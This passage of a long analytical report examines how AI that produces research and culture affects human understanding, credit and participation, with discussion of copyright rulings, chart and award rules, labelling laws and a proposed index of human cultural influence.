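The 3SUM paper shows that the older process can still work when a machine makes the discovery, but it took two leading specialists, whom Anthropic chose and offered to pay. If AI produces such results faster than specialists can explain them, mathematicians will have a backlog of unexplained proofs, much as a laboratory can have a backlog of untested hypotheses. Companies can add to the problem by keeping their methods private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, but Scientific American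 reports that the methods didn't appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

### Cures that nobody understands

Outside mathematics, people can benefit from a finding without knowing how it was reached. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but scientists didn't work out its main mechanism until the early 1970s. If an AI system designs a drug for the kidney disease and a trial shows that fewer workers die when they take it, the workers benefit even if no scientist can explain why the drug works.

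Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, applies this argument to mathematics in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He calls understanding partly a luxury. Finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and now anyone can do it by satellite without expertise. He also notes that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. Nguyen's employer builds such AI systems, but that doesn't determine whether his argument is sound.

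The argument is a good one for finished products. People can use satellite navigation without understanding it, though engineers need to understand it when it fails. Doctors can even discover some dangers without knowing the mechanism. They linked aspirin to a rare and often fatal illness in children by comparing sick children with healthy ones. Later children were protected because somebody noticed the harm and warned parents.

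Understanding why a finding holds is more useful for deciding what to do next than having only the result, because the explanation can reveal options that weren't tested. If a company asks an AI for a drug to treat workers' kidney disease, it may get one that works. But once people know that heat and dehydration cause the disease, the workers can ask for shade and rest breaks, and may never need the drug.

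The argument from cures also hardly applies to results like the 3SUM algorithm, which has no practical users so far. For now, the algorithm's main benefit is what it teaches researchers, whether or not understanding is good in itself.

In the other response on the same site, the mathematician Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most but criticises the profession, pointing out that universities have long hired and promoted people by counting their papers. In Proofs and Prompts he also questions the assumption that AI's abilities will stop at proving theorems. If models become good teachers, people could understand more mathematics than they do now while discovering less of it.

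### Who gets the credit

Credit matters partly because it affects which questions scientists choose. In a 1990 paper on the division of labour in science, Kitcher argued that ambition can usefully spread researchers across different approaches, because being first is easier where there are fewer rivals.

Suppose solving a famous problem earns 100 units of prestige and solving an obscure one earns 40, and teams working on the same problem are equally likely to solve it. With seven teams, five will work on the famous problem and two on the obscure one, since each team can then expect 20 units and would get less by switching. Now suppose the teams belong to AI companies, which value solving the obscure problem at only 10 because it won't impress customers. All seven will work on the famous problem, where each can expect about 14.

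Researchers haven't settled how to credit AI. Alman and Vassilevska Williams are the 3SUM paper's authors and take full responsibility for it, but they say in the abstract that Claude discovered the algorithm. This is truthful about where the idea came from, but Claude has no career to advance, so its share of the prestige goes mainly to Anthropic. A rule that gives all the credit to people might keep them working on obscure problems, or it might just reward whoever can afford the best model.

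### When AI also proposes the questions

People chose the starting point for the 3SUM session, but the model then switched to a question of its own. If AI systems regularly proposed research questions, their proposals might be no worse than scientists' own. A system that read clinic records from every district might notice the kidney disease years before a university did. Human scientists follow fashion and money, and Kitcher's ideal is a criticism of science as people already run it.

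AI can also influence questions that people still choose. Guilbeault and colleagues describe research that uses the published literature to predict near-simultaneous discoveries by scientists working independently. They connect this to the historian Paul Forman's argument that culture affects which scientific ideas people can imagine. If it does, AI systems that write much of the literature will affect what scientists think to ask.

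Funders have the most direct control, because they can refuse to pay for a question. How well they represent people's needs depends on who they are, since a government may hear from voters and a charity from patients, while a company mostly hears from customers. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, calls for more public oversight of the AI industry and public investment in computing, according to The Next Web. Public computers would let a kidney specialist pursue a question that no AI company wants to pay for, but she would still have to persuade whoever allocates the computing time.

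Buyers influence research in proportion to what they can spend. Eflornithine is an effective treatment for sleeping sickness, a deadly disease that mostly affects poor people in rural Africa. Its manufacturer stopped making it in the 1990s because it earned too little. In 2000 the same substance went on sale in a cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair. After pressure from Médecins Sans Frontières and the World Health Organization, the company agreed in 2001 to donate the drug. Scientists had already shown that it worked, but patients got it reliably only because other people campaigned for them.

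Regulators protect people from bad findings much better than from neglect of questions that nobody has studied, because they can block a dangerous drug but can't approve one that nobody has developed.

Patients have some power because medical trials can't run without them. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes how AIDS activists in the United States changed the design of drug trials in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They learned the science, protested, and could point out that desperate patients would break the rules of trials they thought unfair. If simulations ever replaced most trials, patients would lose this leverage, as writers may lose theirs when a studio can manage without them.

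Mathematics comes closest to research that can continue without human participation, since it needs no patients and few materials. An AI system with its own income could keep proving theorems indefinitely, and Lean would guarantee that each one was true, but nothing would ensure that the theorems mattered to people. Medicine is less likely to lose its connection to human interests, because somebody has to pay for the laboratories and take the drugs. Researchers could look for early signs of drift by comparing how much research each disease receives with how much illness it causes, before and after AI begins to propose the research questions. This comparison would miss illness among groups such as farm workers if nobody had recorded it.

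## Whether taking part in culture is valuable in itself

So far, human participation has mattered because it protects people against culture that serves them badly. Now suppose that AI creates, passes on and judges all culture, and that this culture serves people perfectly. They are as healthy, well informed and moved by their music as they would be if they did the work themselves. The only interest that might still go unmet is any interest they have in doing that work.

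If people in this culture have lost nothing, taking part had only instrumental value. It was a means to something else, and they can drop it once they no longer need it. If they have lost something, taking part also had constitutive value, meaning that it was part of what made their lives good. An activity can have both kinds of value, as when eating with friends keeps a person fed and is also part of the friendship.

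A choir of 40 people might rehearse for two hours a week for 30 weeks, then sing for an hour and a half to an audience of 200. In total, the singers would spend 2,400 hours rehearsing to give listeners 300 hours of music, or eight hours of rehearsal for each hour of listening. If rehearsals are only a means to the concert, an AI choir would save all of that work. But if singing together is good in itself, the rehearsals are most of what the choir provides.

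### Goods that people can only have together

In an influential account, the legal philosopher Denise Réaume calls something a participatory good if one person's enjoyment of it depends on other people enjoying it too (*Group Rights*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Friendships, team games and lively parties qualify, because people produce and enjoy them in the same activity. Clean air is good for everyone in a town, but it doesn't qualify, because each resident would benefit just as much if nobody else did. Jeremy Waldron's *Can communal goods be human rights?* (1987) calls goods of this kind communal and asks whether people can have rights to them.

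*Rights and Participatory Goods* (Morauta 2005) gives the strictest definition of a participatory good, in which the joint activity is itself the good rather than a way of producing it. Looking for a more efficient producer makes no sense under this definition. An AI could supply a concert, but not the singers' experience of singing together.

This definition doesn't show that making culture is valuable in itself. Morauta points out that many joint activities have no value of their own, and that a full theory would have to distinguish these from the ones that do. For example, two people who fill in a tax return together would be happy to let software do it.

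It is also unclear whether the other participants have to be human. Suppose a woman sings with 39 AI voices that respond to hers. Morauta requires more than one individual but doesn't say what counts as an individual. Réaume's version also requires the others to enjoy the singing, so if AI systems enjoy nothing, the AI voices don't count as participants under that version.

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued more broadly, in his essay "Irreducibly Social Goods", that some goods are inherently social. Households in a valley share a dam only because none of them could afford its own. Taylor thought that other goods, such as friendship, are valuable partly because people share them. He also argued that some goods are conceivable only within a culture. For example, people must learn from others what a selfless act or an original poem is before they can admire one. Rothfork, in *Charles Taylor,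 Philosophical Arguments*, quotes his conclusion that treating culture as a mere instrument in such cases "rests on a confusion", since people can't reach these goods any other way.

Taylor's argument about conceivable goods supports having a culture more than taking part in one. Children who learned from AI systems what poems are could admire them even if no human had kept the tradition going. His point about friendship is more relevant to taking part, because nobody can delegate a friendship.

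### A right that others can't be forced to fulfil

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to participate freely in the cultural life of the community, and lists enjoying the arts separately. In 2009 the UN committee that monitors a later treaty on cultural rights interpreted taking part to include contributing to culture as well as having access to it. So supplying people with good art isn't enough to satisfy the right. But this doesn't show that taking part is valuable in itself, since a right to take part could exist mainly for its results, such as stopping governments from silencing minorities.

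An AI-run culture could also respect this right completely. Nobody would stop the choir from meeting, but its members also need one another to turn up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a right to play in an orchestra from a right that there be an orchestra. Réaume argues that only groups can hold the second kind of right, and that they hold it against outsiders. A linguistic minority might have a right to public arrangements that help it keep using its language, but it would have no right to make reluctant members speak it.

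Morauta replies that an individual could have a right to a participatory good if her interest in it were strong enough and the burden on others light enough. But he doubts that anyone has a right that others speak her native language with her. He also discusses the argument that some of these goods exist only when people take part voluntarily, and that nobody can have a duty to do something voluntarily.

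Participatory goods can therefore disappear without anyone violating anyone's rights, even if most people want to keep them. Suppose a choir has 40 singers. An evening with the full choir is worth 10 to each of them, and proportionately less as numbers fall. The value of an evening at home with AI music is spread evenly across the singers from 0 to 9, so everyone comes to the choir. Then the AI music improves and the range becomes 0 to 11. Four singers leave, which makes the choir worse for the rest, and three more leave the next term. After ten terms about 15 remain and the choir is still shrinking, even though 36 of the 40 would rather sing in a full choir than stay at home. A company that looked only at how the singers spent their evenings would conclude that most of them preferred its music.

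### Doing things and seeming to do them

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank. He expected readers to refuse to plug in for life. One of his explanations was that people want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them. If he was right, a culture could leave people fully satisfied and still deprive them of something that matters to them.

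The AI-run culture isn't much like the tank, though. Its songs are real, its listeners know where the songs came from, and they can still raise children or climb mountains. People may also refuse the tank partly because they dislike change. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave it, nearly half chose to stay in the version that gave no details about their lives outside.

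C. Thi Nguyen's *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) gives a more specific account of why doing something can matter. In what Nguyen calls striving play, people adopt a goal for the sake of the struggle to reach it. A climber, for example, tries hard to reach the top but would turn down a helicopter ride there. If singers rehearse for the same reason, a better recording of the piece doesn't make rehearsing less worthwhile for them.

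Other cultural work has a goal that people care about for its own sake. A songwriter who wants to comfort her father might be glad if somebody else wrote a song that comforted him more. A scientist who cared more about her own struggle than about curing the farm workers' kidney disease would have her priorities wrong. The mathematicians who value understanding over answers are an intermediate case, because nobody can understand a proof for someone else.

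### The case for leaving it to AI

Most people already consume far more culture than they make. Someone can listen to music every day for 50 years and never write a song. If making culture were essential to a good life, most people would lack something essential, but few of them seem to mind.

Audiences also take part in culture when they recommend songs, argue about films and retell jokes, but they could do all of this with songs, films and jokes made by AI. The constitutive view therefore needs a definition of participation under which most people have taken part, but something could stop them from doing so. The view is most plausible for activities that people do directly with one another, such as singing, worshipping, telling stories and deciding on rules.

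People can also benefit from a culture they take no part in. A reader in Norway may love the haiku of Matsuo Bashō, a Japanese poet who died in 1694, though she could never have influenced his work. AI-made poems could enrich her life in the same way. But Bashō's poems don't replace Norwegian literature, and she can still write and argue about poetry with people who share her language.

The strongest reason to leave culture to AI is that people may be worse at it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that handing decisions to AI is bad. He thinks it could be very good if the AI is aligned, because people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he compares human decision-making to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He would judge decisions by whether they are good for people or are what people would have wanted. He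 would not want to limit culture to what people can engage with, even if AI helped them.

Davidson is surely right about cases where the result matters most. If an AI system judges drug safety better than any human panel, keeping the panel involved doesn't justify letting patients die. His comparison with a child is less persuasive for the rest of culture. Parents don't let a ten-year-old choose the mortgage, but they do let her make her own drawings, even though an illustrator would make better ones. Someone who thinks taking part is good in itself can accept both judgements, because they don't have to think it outweighs everything else.

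### The same work with a different label

The economist Cowen (2026) argued in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, that some work has a special meaning because a human made it. His examples included the philosophy of Hegel and Kant, and Taylor Swift singing as a woman who is in love and has just married. He expects human creators to compete with AI by putting as much personal meaning as possible into their work. This claim is about who made a work, so it could be true even for people who only listen.

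To test whether audiences care if a person made a work, researchers have shown people the same work with different labels. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated creative writing produced by ChatGPT. In a typical experiment, the researchers told some readers that ChatGPT was the author and others that a person was. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that ratings fell by an average of 6.2 per cent when readers were told that AI wrote the work, which would lower a score of 5 out of 7 to about 4.7.

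The drop seems to occur mainly because readers find the work less authentic. Presenting the AI as more humanlike, or as a collaborator, didn't reliably reduce the drop. But the *Online Appendix* shows that the effect varied between experiments. In one experiment with 2,755 participants, the main analysis found a significant drop in enjoyment but not in ratings of quality or creativity. In another, the label reduced enjoyment less when the characters were aliens than when they were human.

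Results for pictures are similar. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined earlier experiments and found that AI labels had a small negative effect on emotional responses and judgements of value (27 studies) and a moderate one on how much meaning people found in the work (26 studies). The measure of meaning included judgements of how profound and creative the work was, according to Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*. Younger people showed a much weaker bias, and in some settings it almost vanished. De Rooij thinks it may fade, as early hostility to photography did. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues, in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, suggest that results conflict partly because only some experiments have people compare works.

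When AI work is unlabelled, people often like it and credit it to a human. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses an online test in which 11,123 people tried to identify the AI-generated pictures among 50. The median score was 60 per cent. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 77 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when others judged the same pictures. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-made favourite, and four-fifths of these believed that a person had made it. The results don't show whether people liked the pictures because they seemed human-made or thought them human-made because they liked them.

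These experiments show that many people value human authorship, but not that it is valuable. In a 2008 experiment, people enjoyed the same wine more when they believed it was expensive, which is no reason to think that a high price makes wine better. Dislike of AI labels could be a similar prejudice, or it could be a reasonable response to learning that nobody meant what a poem seems to say. The ratings don't show which. If this dislike fades as today's young people age, that won't prove human authorship never mattered, since people can stop caring about something good.

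The experiments also don't test the value of taking part, because the participants were all readers or viewers. In 2012 the psychologist Michael Norton and his colleagues came closer when they found that people would pay more for a plain storage box if they had assembled it themselves. This too is evidence about what people value, and it doesn't show whether they overrated their own handiwork or were right to care about having built something.

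### What chess players kept

Chess is the most common example of an activity that survived after machines got better at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within a decade or so no human could compete with the best programs. Yet Chess.com had more than 100 million registered members by the end of 2022. They use programs to study, but they mostly want to play against other people and watch them play.

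This fits Nguyen's account, since a game of chess has no product that a machine could supply more cheaply. It also depends on players agreeing not to use computers during games. International correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move, allows computer assistance, and its top players now draw nearly all their games. Some players also lose interest when they know they can never be the best. Lee Sedol retired from Go three years after losing to AlphaGo and said that nobody could defeat AI.

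Most creators are in a weaker position than chess players. An illustrator can go on drawing after publishers switch to AI, but she loses her income, most of her audience and perhaps the time to practise. Chess grandmasters earned their living from people who wanted to watch or learn from humans. Cowen expects something similar in music and philosophy, but with fewer creators, each more important. Audiences would then still get work by humans, but fewer people could make it for a living.

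He also expects some kinds of participation to grow. He guesses that about 2 per cent of people might use AI to write their own sacred books, mostly as additions to existing religions. Someone who does this takes an active part in her religion even if the AI writes most of the sentences. But unless others read, recite or argue about the book, she has a private hobby, not the communal good Réaume describes.

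### Playing on without influence

Machines now play chess better than people do, but people still control the game. They write its rules, organise its championships and decide which games are worth remembering. Chess is good evidence that people can enjoy an activity in which machines surpass them, but much weaker evidence about whether they would be content if nothing they did affected the wider culture.

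For some activities, influence over the wider culture hardly matters. A town choir needs a room, some music and enough singers, and its members may not care whether anyone outside the town ever hears them. But a protest singer who knows that the songs could not change any law or opinion has lost much of the reason for singing. Parents who teach a child their language also hope that the child will find it useful and that its speakers will keep adapting it to their lives.

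Taylor thinks influence is part of what makes self-government valuable. Rothfork quotes him describing participation in one's own rule as an essential component of human dignity. Davidson could reply that a single citizen has almost no influence. Even if 10 million voters each tossed a coin to choose between two candidates, the chance that one particular vote would decide the result is only about 1 in 4,000. But the voters together decide the result, and they would lose that influence if an AI chose the government, even if it always chose the one they would have elected.

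Cowen predicts people won't let this happen. He expects AI systems to become better than people at debating which institutions have legitimate authority, but he thinks people will insist on having that debate themselves. He also thinks people will have too much meaning in their lives for a long time, because they will have to rebuild every institution around AI. If he is right, much of that meaning will come from work that has consequences, so we can't infer from it how people would feel once AI could do that work too.

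If an AI system that already knew the needs of the residents of the block of flats set the quiet hours, the residents could still meet every month to discuss them. The discussions might be friendly and the hours ideal, but the residents would not be making the rule. Some might come for the company, but others would stay at home once they realised that the meetings didn't affect the hours, and those who enjoyed the meetings would then have fewer people to meet.

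## Rules that reserve cultural roles for people

Residents of a block of flats could keep control of their quiet hours by agreeing that only residents may set them. Courts, awards bodies, record companies and governments have begun to adopt similar rules for culture. Some of these rules protect people's role in creating culture, while others are meant to tell audiences what AI made or to keep people in charge of judging. Most are so new that there is little evidence of their effects.

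### Who counts as an author

American law gives copyright only to works with a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this by trying to register a picture that his AI system had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). It could still take up the question in a later case (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*).

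Courts still have to decide how much a person must contribute to an AI-assisted work to hold copyright in it. According to Romano Law, Jason Allen says he spent more than 100 hours making one picture with Midjourney by refining prompts, choosing among hundreds of images and editing the results. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because it believed the AI system had produced the expressive elements. Allen's lawsuit was still pending in May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) describes another suit from that month, over a photograph that its owner had restyled with AI in the manner of Van Gogh. A Beijing court was more generous in 2023, when it gave copyright in an AI-generated image to the person who had chosen the prompts and settings.

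Denying copyright to AI work lets rivals copy it, which can strengthen human creators' bargaining position, although anyone can still sell the work. In the earlier example of a television series worth £100 million, the writers received £40 million when the studio could have earned £40 million from an AI version. If rivals could legally copy the AI version, it might earn only £10 million, and the writers would receive £55 million under the same formula. This works only if the studio can't pass off an AI script as human-written. Denying copyright also does little to restrain a music service that generates a new song for each listener, because nobody gains much by copying those songs.

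Copyright law may also reward the wrong contribution, because it protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself. In the story-writing experiment by Li and colleagues, people who planned a story added more variety to the finished work than people who wrote the first draft.

### Awards and charts

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) covers films released in 2026, which will compete for awards in 2027. Acting awards can go only to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and screenplays must have human authors. The Academy may ask how film-makers used AI. Binns and Thomas (2026) stress that the rules don't ban AI, and that voters must judge for themselves whether people directed the creative work. When reporters asked about an AI-generated performance by Val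 Kilmer, an Academy leader said the Academy would review the case individually, according to Euronews' *Oscars new rules announced* (2026).

IFPI (2026), which represents record companies worldwide, announced principles for official music charts on 30 July 2026. Under these principles, charts should accept a recording made with generative AI only if the AI service is lawful and authorised, the track is "substantially human made", and there is no concern that someone has manipulated its streams. IFPI has applied the principles to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It is working with national bodies to extend them to more than 20 other charts, but its list doesn't include the American or British charts.

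Australia's record industry association, ARIA, adopted the principles starting with the chart dated 31 August (ARIA, 2026). For a song to chart, humans must have written it and performed the lead vocal and main instruments (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*). ARIA can remove a song after it has charted and take back a number one award, and artists can submit evidence to contest its decisions.

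A week before the rule took effect, a cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" by the producer Josh Fawaz was fourth on ARIA's chart of singles by Australian artists. Its vocals and drums came from AI. The cover had spent 16 weeks on the chart, and The Music Network reports more than 38 million plays on Spotify. Its Spotify credits mentioned the AI only after journalists investigated.

Leaving such a song out makes the chart a less accurate record of what people play, although ARIA's chief executive promised that it would remain a "transparent measurement" of Australian listening. But charts also influence what people play, as the Music Lab experiments showed, so the rule reduces the advantage AI tracks get from already being popular. Publishing a second chart that included everything would preserve the information but might restore some of that advantage.

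The rule also protects musicians' work better than it protects their influence. A producer could have AI write a song and pay a singer to perform it exactly as instructed. That would break the requirement for a human songwriter, but the recording would contain little evidence of the breach. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) had criticised earlier chart and labelling rules for ignoring AI-assisted songwriting and called the gap unenforceable. Australia's rule makes the requirement explicit but doesn't solve the problem of enforcing it.

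IFPI's principles serve record companies as well as musicians. A songwriter who sings and plays every instrument except the drums could lose her place on the chart because her drum software came from a company without a licence. The licence requirement supports the licensing deals discussed earlier, whether or not it gives people more influence over music.

### Labels and platform limits

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a way that software can detect. People who publish deepfakes must disclose them. People who publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An AI song that imitates nobody may therefore carry only a mark that listeners never notice. These duties began to apply in August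 2026, although lawmakers gave systems already on the market extra time to add the marks.

China's rules, in force since September 2025, go further by requiring AI-generated content to carry both labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in the file. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about suspected AI-generated content.

The music industry has its own voluntary labels, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted", which ARIA welcomed on 10 July 2026. Some platforms also limit AI music. Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, banned music made wholly or substantially with AI in January 2026. Spotify allows AI music but said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year. Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. Few people play these tracks on Deezer, but many of them might have found few listeners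 even without these measures.

Labels can help people who care how a work was made, but only if those people notice them. Even then, the experiments described earlier suggest that a label changes what people think of a work more than what they will pay for it.

Partial labelling can also mislead. In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. Listeners may similarly assume that any song without an AI label was made by humans.

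Detection errors make this worse. Suppose a service receives 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human tracks a day, and its software misses 5 per cent of the AI tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human ones. Each day, 4,500 AI tracks would pass as human and 900 human tracks would be labelled as AI. If AI music became impossible to detect, labels would depend on producers' honesty, and those who told the truth would be at a disadvantage.

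### Keeping people in charge of judging

The Academy leaves the choice of winners to its more than 11,000 members. Its 2026 rules are also meant to ensure that members look at the work. To vote in the final round for visual effects, members must watch three-minute reels showing shots before and after the effects. Make-up artists and hairstylists must attend at least one of two meetings to vote in their category's preliminary round. These rules are sensible because a human jury adds little if its members don't watch the films. But a member who has watched everything could still ask an AI system how to vote.

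Other rules give ordinary users some control. Since August 2023, the EU has required the largest online platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Since March 2022, China has required services to let users switch off personalised recommendations. These rights affect only the people who use them, and most people keep the default settings.

Switching off a recommender doesn't necessarily improve what people see. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of the usual ranked ones. Over three months, these users spent less time on the platforms but saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

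More specific controls can also be weak. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation reported that YouTube's "not interested" button prevented only about 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations, while blocking a whole channel prevented 43 per cent.

### The Cultural Human Influence Index

A government that wanted to protect all three roles would need some way to tell whether people were losing them. Sahoo proposes the weighted average introduced at the start of this report, the Cultural Human Influence Index, for this purpose. Its four components are

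π_p = 1 − Σ α_d·A_d

π_s = Σ r_c·H_c / Σ r_c

π_r = ρ_HH / (ρ_HH + ρ_HA)

π_d = min(1, S_AI / S_base).

In the production component, A_d is the AI share of the time people spend on one kind of culture, such as music, and α_d is the importance of that kind. In the selection component, H_c is the share of a channel's curation decisions that people meaningfully oversee, and r_c is the channel's reach. The interaction component compares time spent with people (ρ_HH) to time spent with AI (ρ_HA). The last component divides the Shannon entropy of AI-made culture by that of human culture. Shannon entropy is a measure of variety that is higher when works are spread evenly over many categories.

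The table applies these formulas to an imaginary country.

| Component | Invented figures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Production | AI has 10% of attention in music and 30% in video, which count equally | 0.80 |
| Selection | People oversee every choice on a channel that reaches 2 million and 75% of choices on one that reaches 8 million | 0.80 |
| Interaction | 18 hours a week with people and 2 with AI | 0.90 |
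| Diversity | AI entropy is 1.5 bits and human entropy is 2 bits | 0.75 |

With equal weights, the country scores 0.81. Suppose its drinking water is making people ill and the government forbids anyone to mention it. Human songwriters avoid the subject, and human editors remove any reference to it. The country would still score 0.81, because the index counts the editors' decisions as human influence whatever they decide. Its culture would be largely human but wouldn't respond to a serious harm.

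The diversity score can rise as culture gets narrower. Suppose AI output stays the same while human culture shrinks from four equally common styles to two, which lowers its entropy from 2 bits to 1. The diversity score then rises from 0.75 to its maximum of 1, and the overall index rises to 0.88. Sahoo recognises that a shrinking human baseline is a problem and says regulators would have to adjust the minimum score.

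Sahoo counts human oversight as meaningful only if people can override the algorithm and do so often enough. This standard guards against editors who approve everything, but an editor who has to change 5 per cent of a playlist could meet it by swapping songs at random.

Under Sahoo's plan, regulators would open a review if any component fell by more than a set number of points in a year, and the companies responsible would have to justify themselves. Sahoo argues that, if the measurements were accurate, cultural misalignment could then spread unnoticed to politics and the economy for at most a year. But if the limit were 5 points, a component could fall by 4 points every year, from 80 to 40 over a decade, without triggering a review. A limit on the total fall since the first measurement would close this gap.

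### Moving the problem to the state

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to protect culture may only shift the burden to the state. A government with the power to decide which cultural expression is acceptable could use that power to control how citizens understand the world. AI may also be making that government less dependent on its citizens. They argue that making the state more democratic doesn't fully solve this, because voters whose values have drifted will pass those values on to the state.

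This objection is much stronger against some rules than others. A court can decide whether a person made a picture without approving of it. A right to switch off profiling gives users more control without giving officials a say over content. But an official who decides which AI systems are culturally acceptable has considerable power over what people read and hear. Labels can also help censors, since the hidden labels China requires identify the service that produced the content.

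Sahoo proposes giving this power to citizens' assemblies instead of ministers. Assembly members would be chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for minority communities, and their decisions would bind regulators. Courts could review those decisions to protect fundamental rights. This would be safer than leaving the power with a ministry, but the state would still have to fund the assemblies and enforce their decisions. Sahoo also acknowledges that organised interests could capture the assemblies.

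Kulveit and colleagues also mention taxing AI revenue and subsidising human participation. A government could do this without banning any AI work, but people who depended on its grants might hesitate to criticise it. The government could reduce this danger by giving the money to audiences to spend on human work of their choice.

Letting industry set the rules avoids giving power to the state, but it gives that power to companies with their own interests, as the chart rules show.

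### Useful work that rules could block

Restrictions on AI can also prevent work that people want. A stroke in 2013 left the country singer Randy Travis barely able to sing. In 2024 he released a new song that another man had sung, using AI to turn the recording into Travis's voice with his approval. The organizers of a chart with Australia's rules would have to decide whether a human had performed the lead vocal.

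The usual reply is that rules for awards and charts only affect what gets honoured or counted. Travis could still release his song, and his fans could still play it. An awards body could also create a separate category for such work. This reply is good for prizes but weaker when a platform bans AI music altogether, especially if artists have few other ways to reach an audience.

Sahoo's plan would have larger drawbacks, because new classes of AI cultural applications would need permission before anyone could use them. Assemblies would work in 18-month cycles, so people might wait a long time for a tool that helped them sing after a stroke. Sahoo proves that a new class of application can't disempower people culturally while it awaits approval, but only because nobody can use it, which also means it can't help anyone. Applications in classes that already had permission could launch without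 review, which would reduce these drawbacks.

Kulveit and colleagues agree that limits on AI often mean giving up something valuable, and add that the more people give up, the stronger their incentive to evade the limits. Countries with strict limits may also fall behind those without them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, though perhaps important ones.

A community might also choose to have more AI in its culture. Sahoo says governments should respect that choice even if the index falls, but should preserve the community's ability to change its mind. That ability would depend partly on whether enough people still knew how to write the songs, run the stations and judge the results.
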